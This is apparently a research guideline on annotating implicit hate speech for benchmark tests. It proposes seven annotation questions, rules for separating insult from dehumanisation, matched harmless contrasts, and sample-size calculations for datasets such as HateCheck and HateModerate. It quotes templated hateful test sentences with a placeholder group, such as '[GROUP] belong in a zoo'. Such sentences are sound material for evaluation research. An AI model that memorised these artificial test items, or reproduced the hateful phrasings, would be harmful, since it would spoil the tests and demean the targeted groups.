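When a definition of hate speech leaves a criterion open, annotators have to decide for themselves. Khurana and colleagues reviewed 20 English datasets and found that none specified whether the speaker matters. According to their table, 14 also left the link to the target group unspecified.

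For implicit derogation, the choice of consequences probably matters most. The zoo sentence names its target but doesn't openly call for violence or hatred, so it may count as hate speech only if the definition includes insults. Khurana and colleagues' sample guideline, based on Dutch criminal law, includes insults to a group's race, religion, sexuality or disability but not its gender. An annotator who considered the zoo sentence only an insult would have to label it hate speech if it was about a religious group but not if it was about women. The researchers call the exclusion of gender debatable, but a test of compliance with that law has to apply it.

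Melis and colleagues used a finer breakdown of the same kind, with 14 elements that they combined in prompts. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies the five criteria to a planned dataset about sexual orientation, and its definition covers insults as well as incitement.

Another way to set the definition is to take it from a platform's policy. For *HateModerate*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) divided Facebook's hate speech policy of November 2022 into 41 clauses and had graduate students collect examples of each. Other annotators checked the matches, and the researchers dropped any example that even one of them rejected. The final dataset has 4,796 hateful and 2,908 harmless examples.

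Because each example belongs to a clause, the labels are easier to update. After Meta stopped listing most comparisons with disease and objects, an evaluator could have relabelled only the examples under those clauses. Clauses also help show which kinds of hateful content detectors miss. Four detectors available in 2023 missed an average of 34% of the hateful examples in the most severe tier, which includes dehumanisation, and 59% in the third tier, which includes excluding people from the labour market.

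HateModerate is less suitable for testing implicit derogation. Its annotators found many examples by searching for words such as "filth" and "dirt", and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain few implicit sentences.

### Seven questions for each text

| Question | Possible answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the target? | A protected group or its members; an institution, policy or belief; someone else; nobody | Published |
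| What does the writer do with the claim? | Endorses it; quotes or discusses it; rejects it | Published |
| Is the hostility stated or inferred? | Stated; inferred; there is none | Published |
| What carries the hostility? | Negative trait; comparison; metaphor; exclusion; other | Inferred from several published lists |
| Does the claim deny the group's humanity? | Yes; no | Published as a label, but the test for it is inferred |
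| What does a reader need to know? | Nothing unusual; a particular fact; the surrounding conversation | Inferred |
| How sure is the annotator? | Sure; fairly sure; unsure | Published |

In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), annotators first decided whether a comment targeted anyone and answered further questions only if it did, which saves time. They could also see the title, the original post and earlier comments where these were available.

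Asking annotators about the writer's stance keeps counter-speech separate from hate. *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020) has separate categories for hostility, criticism, counter-speech and discussion of prejudice. A news report that a politician called [GROUP] vermin neither endorses nor rejects the insult, so annotators also need an option for reports that take no stance.

Annotators can decide whether hostility is stated by trying to underline the words that express it. In "[GROUP] are vermin", they could underline "vermin". No part of the zoo sentence is hostile by itself, so its hostility is inferred. The annotators of *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of 10,000 Persian tweets, highlighted the shortest passage that justified each hateful label. Deciding whether hostility is stated will probably remain difficult even with training. After a pilot with 250 tweets and detailed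 written guidelines, the *ParsHate* annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful but only 0.51 on implicit hate.

Annotators should be able to choose more than one answer to the question about what expresses the hostility. For example, "My dog is smarter than any [GROUP]" is a comparison that also attributes a negative trait, stupidity.

If a text's meaning depends on a conversation that annotators can't see, they should write down the two most likely readings. This adapts the LLM instructions in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, which require at least two readings, each with a confidence level, when the clues are weak. Those instructions also require the model to treat its guessed context as real. Human annotators shouldn't do that, because their guesses would then become part of the gold label.

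Recording annotators' confidence helps to explain their disagreement. When Engelmann and colleagues excluded passages that either annotator was unsure about, Krippendorff's alpha for dehumanisation rose from about 0.49 to 0.55. Some of the disagreement therefore came from passages that at least one annotator had already found doubtful.

A fixed rule then turns the answers into a label. In the simplest version, a text is hateful if its target is a protected group or its members, the writer endorses the claim, and the hostility is stated or inferred. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) uses this approach with several datasets, each with its own rule. For HateCheck, a text counts as hateful if it targets a protected group and conveys abuse toward that target. A platform that bans only dehumanisation could require a "yes" to the question about humanity without having the texts annotated again.

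*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for detection. An LLM answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, and a small decision tree combines the answers. Ordinary trained classifiers usually did better on data like their training data, but the checklist's performance held up better on other datasets. This supports splitting the judgement into separate questions, although the evidence is about models, not human annotators.

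### Rules for hard boundaries

**Insult or dehumanisation.** Annotators should answer "yes" to the question about humanity if the claim does any of the following:

- equates people with animals, pests, disease or objects, or describes them as behaving like these
- ranks them below an animal or object, or gives them the treatment meant for one
- says that they lack something all people have, such as the ability to feel pain or love their children

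Otherwise, the claim is an insult or another kind of derogation. "[GROUP] are filthy" is an insult, because people can be filthy, while "[GROUP] are filth" equates them with a substance.

Part of this rule has a precedent in *Hateful Messages* (Fillies et al., 2023), which labelled teenagers' chat messages and separated negative stereotyping ("All blondes are stupid") from dehumanisation, which pairs people with something outside the human species. The rest is inferred from Haslam's theory and from the indirect comparisons that models often miss. The rule is broader than the one in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, which requires dehumanising content to be literal. Applied strictly, that requirement would probably exclude the zoo sentence.

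**Worn or active metaphor.** This rule is entirely inferred. Annotators replace the metaphor with a plain expression and check what the sentence loses. Changing "a flood of arrivals" to "a large number of arrivals" loses only some vividness, so the metaphor is worn. Changing "Swarms of [GROUP] are infesting our government" to "Many [GROUP] work in our government" removes the contempt, so the metaphor is active. A second word from the same image, as when a "flood" threatens to "drown" a town, is another sign of an active metaphor. Annotators should still record worn metaphors, because they may matter to a study of news coverage even if a moderator should leave each article alone.

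**Criticism of a policy or of a people.** In *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, annotators recorded the exact target of both hostile and critical tweets, such as "Hong Kongers" or "CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). When the target is unclear, it can help to ask what would have to change for the writer's complaint to end (this test is an inference). The text criticises a policy if a new law or better management would end the complaint, and it is about the people if the complaint would end only when they left or became different people.

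Statements about religion are harder to classify. Khurana and colleagues note that Dutch law protects believers but leaves ample room for negative statements about their religion. They discuss the hashtag "#BanIslam", which might be aimed at the religion but can clearly harm Muslims. Under the test above, the hashtag is about people, because banning a religion means restricting its followers. Annotators may reasonably disagree about such cases, so these should go to adjudication with the "unsure" box ticked.

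### Four labelled examples

| | "Swarms of [GROUP] are infesting our government" | "It's vile to say that swarms of [GROUP] are infesting our government" | "A flood of arrivals has strained housing" | "My dog is smarter than any [GROUP]" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | [GROUP] | [GROUP], in the quoted claim | None; the complaint is about housing | [GROUP] |
| Writer's stance | Endorses | Rejects | Endorses | Endorses |
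| Hostility | Stated ("infesting") | Stated, in the quoted claim | None | Inferred |
| Carried by | Metaphor | Metaphor | Worn metaphor, recorded only | Comparison and negative trait |
| Humanity denied | Yes | Yes, by the quoted claim | No | Yes, by ranking below an animal |
| Knowledge needed | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | Perhaps the conversation | Nothing unusual |
| Confidence | Sure | Sure | Fairly sure | Fairly sure |
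| Result | Explicit dehumanisation | Counter-speech, harmless | Harmless | Implicit derogation, dehumanising |

The last example is the most debatable. A careful annotator could say that the writer is only calling [GROUP] stupid and mentions the dog to exaggerate. The text is hateful either way, so answering "no" to the question about humanity would change only the separate dehumanisation score, not the main label.

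The housing example depends most on context. As a reply to "Why do you want [GROUP] out of this town?", it could be part of an argument for excluding them.

### Choosing and training annotators

Khurana and colleagues recommend including members of the targeted groups because they are more likely to notice subtle attacks, but recruiting them may not be enough. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had 104 people rate deliberately ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half of the annotators had direct experience of the subject, such as having migrated. They found the posts more relevant to their own lives, but their ratings of harm didn't differ significantly from the other annotators'.

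Talking about their own experience made more difference to participants' ratings. Before labelling, some participants discussed a related situation with a chatbot and received a short written account of what they had said. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for participants who skipped this stage. They also agreed with each other less, with an alpha of 0.07 instead of 0.11. Both alphas are very low because Munir and colleagues chose posts that people with different backgrounds would probably read differently. Participants may have inferred from the conversation that the researchers expected them to find harm, though the wider spread of answers is some evidence against that.

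This method suits a dataset meant to record a range of opinion. When the aim is to test a moderator against a policy, the method could be more useful for finding readings that the guideline's writers missed while it is still a draft. The annotators who produce the gold labels then need training in the finished rules.

Published training methods are fairly simple. For *ImpliHateVid* (2025), a dataset of videos, experts labelled 50 examples, novices labelled the same ones, and the two groups discussed the novices' mistakes. Röttger and colleagues gave HateCheck's annotators an introductory session, 100 practice sentences and individual feedback. They also asked members of the relevant communities whether the test sentences with reclaimed slurs were realistic. The practice set for the present guideline should contain plenty of worn metaphors, counter-speech and indirect comparisons, since annotators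 most need to practise the boundary rules.

### Written inferences and adjudication

Whenever annotators infer hostility, they should complete the sentence "The writer thinks that [GROUP] are ..." before choosing a label. Munir and colleagues required at least 50 words of explanation for each post, but one line is enough for a short test sentence.

These lines show whether annotators disagree about the rule or the meaning. If two annotators both write "animals" for the zoo sentence but only one calls it hateful, an adjudicator can use the guideline to settle the disagreement. If one writes "less able" and the other writes "at a disadvantage" for the remark about someone's background, it would be better to keep both readings and leave the sentence out of the main recall score.

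A model can complete the same sentence, and the annotators' lines then serve as gold answers for its inference.

Discussion doesn't always improve agreement. Engelmann and colleagues' annotators discussed their labels after 600 passages, and alpha on the remaining 318 was almost the same as before (0.492 against 0.485). Fillies et al. had annotators label unclear messages together, which produces a single label but can hide their initial disagreement. Annotators should therefore work independently first, and the published dataset should include their original labels as well as the adjudicated one.

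Removing every disputed text would make the test too easy. In HateModerate, one to seven annotators checked each hateful example, and a single rejection removed it. An example that 20% of people would reject has an 80% chance of surviving one check but only a 21% chance of surviving seven (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), so adding annotators under this rule leaves fewer debatable examples in the dataset.

### Matched harmless contrasts

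Every hateful sentence should have two harmless counterparts, one that uses the same key words innocently and one that quotes the claim to reject it. For "[GROUP] belong in a zoo", these could be "[GROUP] work in a zoo" and "Nobody should say that [GROUP] belong in a zoo". HateCheck has no such counterparts for implicit derogation.

Zheng and colleagues found contrasts automatically by ranking harmless sentences on their similarity to the hateful examples for each clause. For the clause on treating people as objects, one of the closest matches was the unrelated sentence "Some men are sexist". About 3.6% of the supposedly harmless examples were hateful or did not fit the clause. People should therefore write the contrasts, or at least check them.

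A useful score is the share of sets in which the system flags the hateful sentence but neither of its partners. A system that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

### How many sentences are enough

HateCheck's test of implicit derogation has 140 sentences. If a system labels 85% of them correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 140) ≈ 0.059

or about 6 percentage points either way. This formula assumes that the sentences are independent, but HateCheck's data file shows that they come from 20 templates, each filled with the names of seven groups. A system that misses the zoo sentence about one group is likely to miss it about others. The effective number of sentences is

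140 / (1 + (7 − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between a system's results on versions of the same template.

| ρ | Effective number of sentences | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | ±5.9 points |
| 0.5 | 35 | ±11.8 points |
| 1 | 20 | ±15.6 points |

The worst case may be realistic. Perspective scored 85.0%, which means it flagged 119 of the 140 sentences. It would flag exactly that many if it caught every version of 17 templates and no version of the other three. Other patterns could produce the same total, but across all of HateCheck's group templates, Perspective's accuracy was nearly the same for every group (79.6% to 80.8%), as you would expect if it usually treated the versions alike.

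This affects how much weight the older comparisons can bear. Perspective scored 98.6% on explicit dehumanisation, which also has 20 templates, so the gap between the two tests is 13.6 points. The margin of error for that difference is about 6 points with 140 independent sentences per test and about 16 with 20. Perspective's gap could therefore be partly an accident of which templates the researchers wrote. Mistral 7B's gap of 39 points is large enough to survive the same correction, which puts the margin at about 23 points. (These margins are rough, because the formula works poorly with small samples and scores close to 100%.)

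At 85% accuracy, a 95% margin of error of 5 points requires (1.96 / 0.05)² × 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 196 independent sentences. A new test should therefore have about 200 separately written sentences in each category it compares. Adding more group names to the same 20 templates would help compare groups but would barely narrow the margin for the category. An evaluator who uses templates can estimate the margin by bootstrapping, which means drawing whole templates at random with replacement, recalculating the score, and repeating this a few thousand times.

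Templates can also leak answers into a prompt. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, Bateni (2026) tested three small models on HateCheck. Without a definition, Llama 3.2 3B scored a macro F1 of 80.2 with no examples in the prompt and 94.3 when the prompt contained the labelled sentences most similar to the test sentence. Bateni warns that these examples may differ from the test sentence only slightly, for instance in the name of the group. All versions of a template should therefore be kept together, either in the test or among the examples.

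### Objections

Seven questions take longer to answer than one, but the test can be small enough to make them practical. A test with 200 implicit sentences, 200 explicit ones and two contrasts for each sentence has 1,200 texts, or 6,000 sets of answers if five annotators label each text. HateCheck's annotators each labelled about 2,000 sentences in a week, so one person working at that speed would need about three weeks. Even if the seven questions took four times as long, ten people could finish in less than two weeks. Labelling a large training set this way would take far more work, and a single question might be the only practical choice there.

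Detailed rules can also make annotators agree on a bad answer. The rule for worn metaphors, for instance, might lead them to ignore language that migrants find degrading. Members of the targeted groups should therefore review the rules before labelling begins. It would also help if separate annotators labelled some of the texts by personal opinion, without seeing the guideline. If most of them object to sentences that the rules classify as harmless, the rules may need changing. Publishing the annotators' answers to each question would let critics apply a different rule to the same data.

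Models may not benefit from being given these criteria. When Bateni added a version of Khurana and colleagues' criteria to a prompt with no examples, macro F1 rose from 75.0 to 82.0 for Gemma 2 2B but fell from 83.1 to 80.9 for Qwen 2.5 3B and from 80.2 to 79.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. These models are far smaller than the leading models of December 2026, so larger ones may use the criteria better. In any case, the guideline's main purpose is to produce gold labels with a clear meaning. Moderators need to know if a model does worse when its prompt contains the definition behind those labels.

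### What to report

Published scores for implicit hate are hard to compare mainly because they leave out some of the following:

- Recall, separately for stated and inferred hostility, for each mechanism, and for dehumanisation. Each figure needs the number of sentences and templates behind it and a margin of error that allows for the templates.
- Recall and false positive rate for each target group. An average would hide gaps like those Jin, Wanner and Koya found for Perspective. HateCheck has only 20 implicit sentences per group, so the margin for one group is about 16 points if recall is 85%, and wider if recall is closer to 50%. Comparing the same sentences across groups is more reliable than comparing the groups' separate scores.
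- False positives on the matched contrasts, separately for innocent uses and for counter-speech.
- The threshold and how the evaluator chose it. When Zheng and colleagues raised Perspective's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, its miss rate on the most severe tier rose from 35% to 62%, while its false positive rate fell from 65% to 43%.
- The full prompt, including the definition, any examples and any conversation supplied with the text.
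- The exact model version and the date of the test, since providers can change a service without changing its name.
- The guideline and the date of the policy it follows, with agreement on each of the seven questions.
- The number of disputed texts, with the model's answers on them kept out of the main score. If 60% of annotators called a text hateful, the report should give that figure beside the model's verdict.
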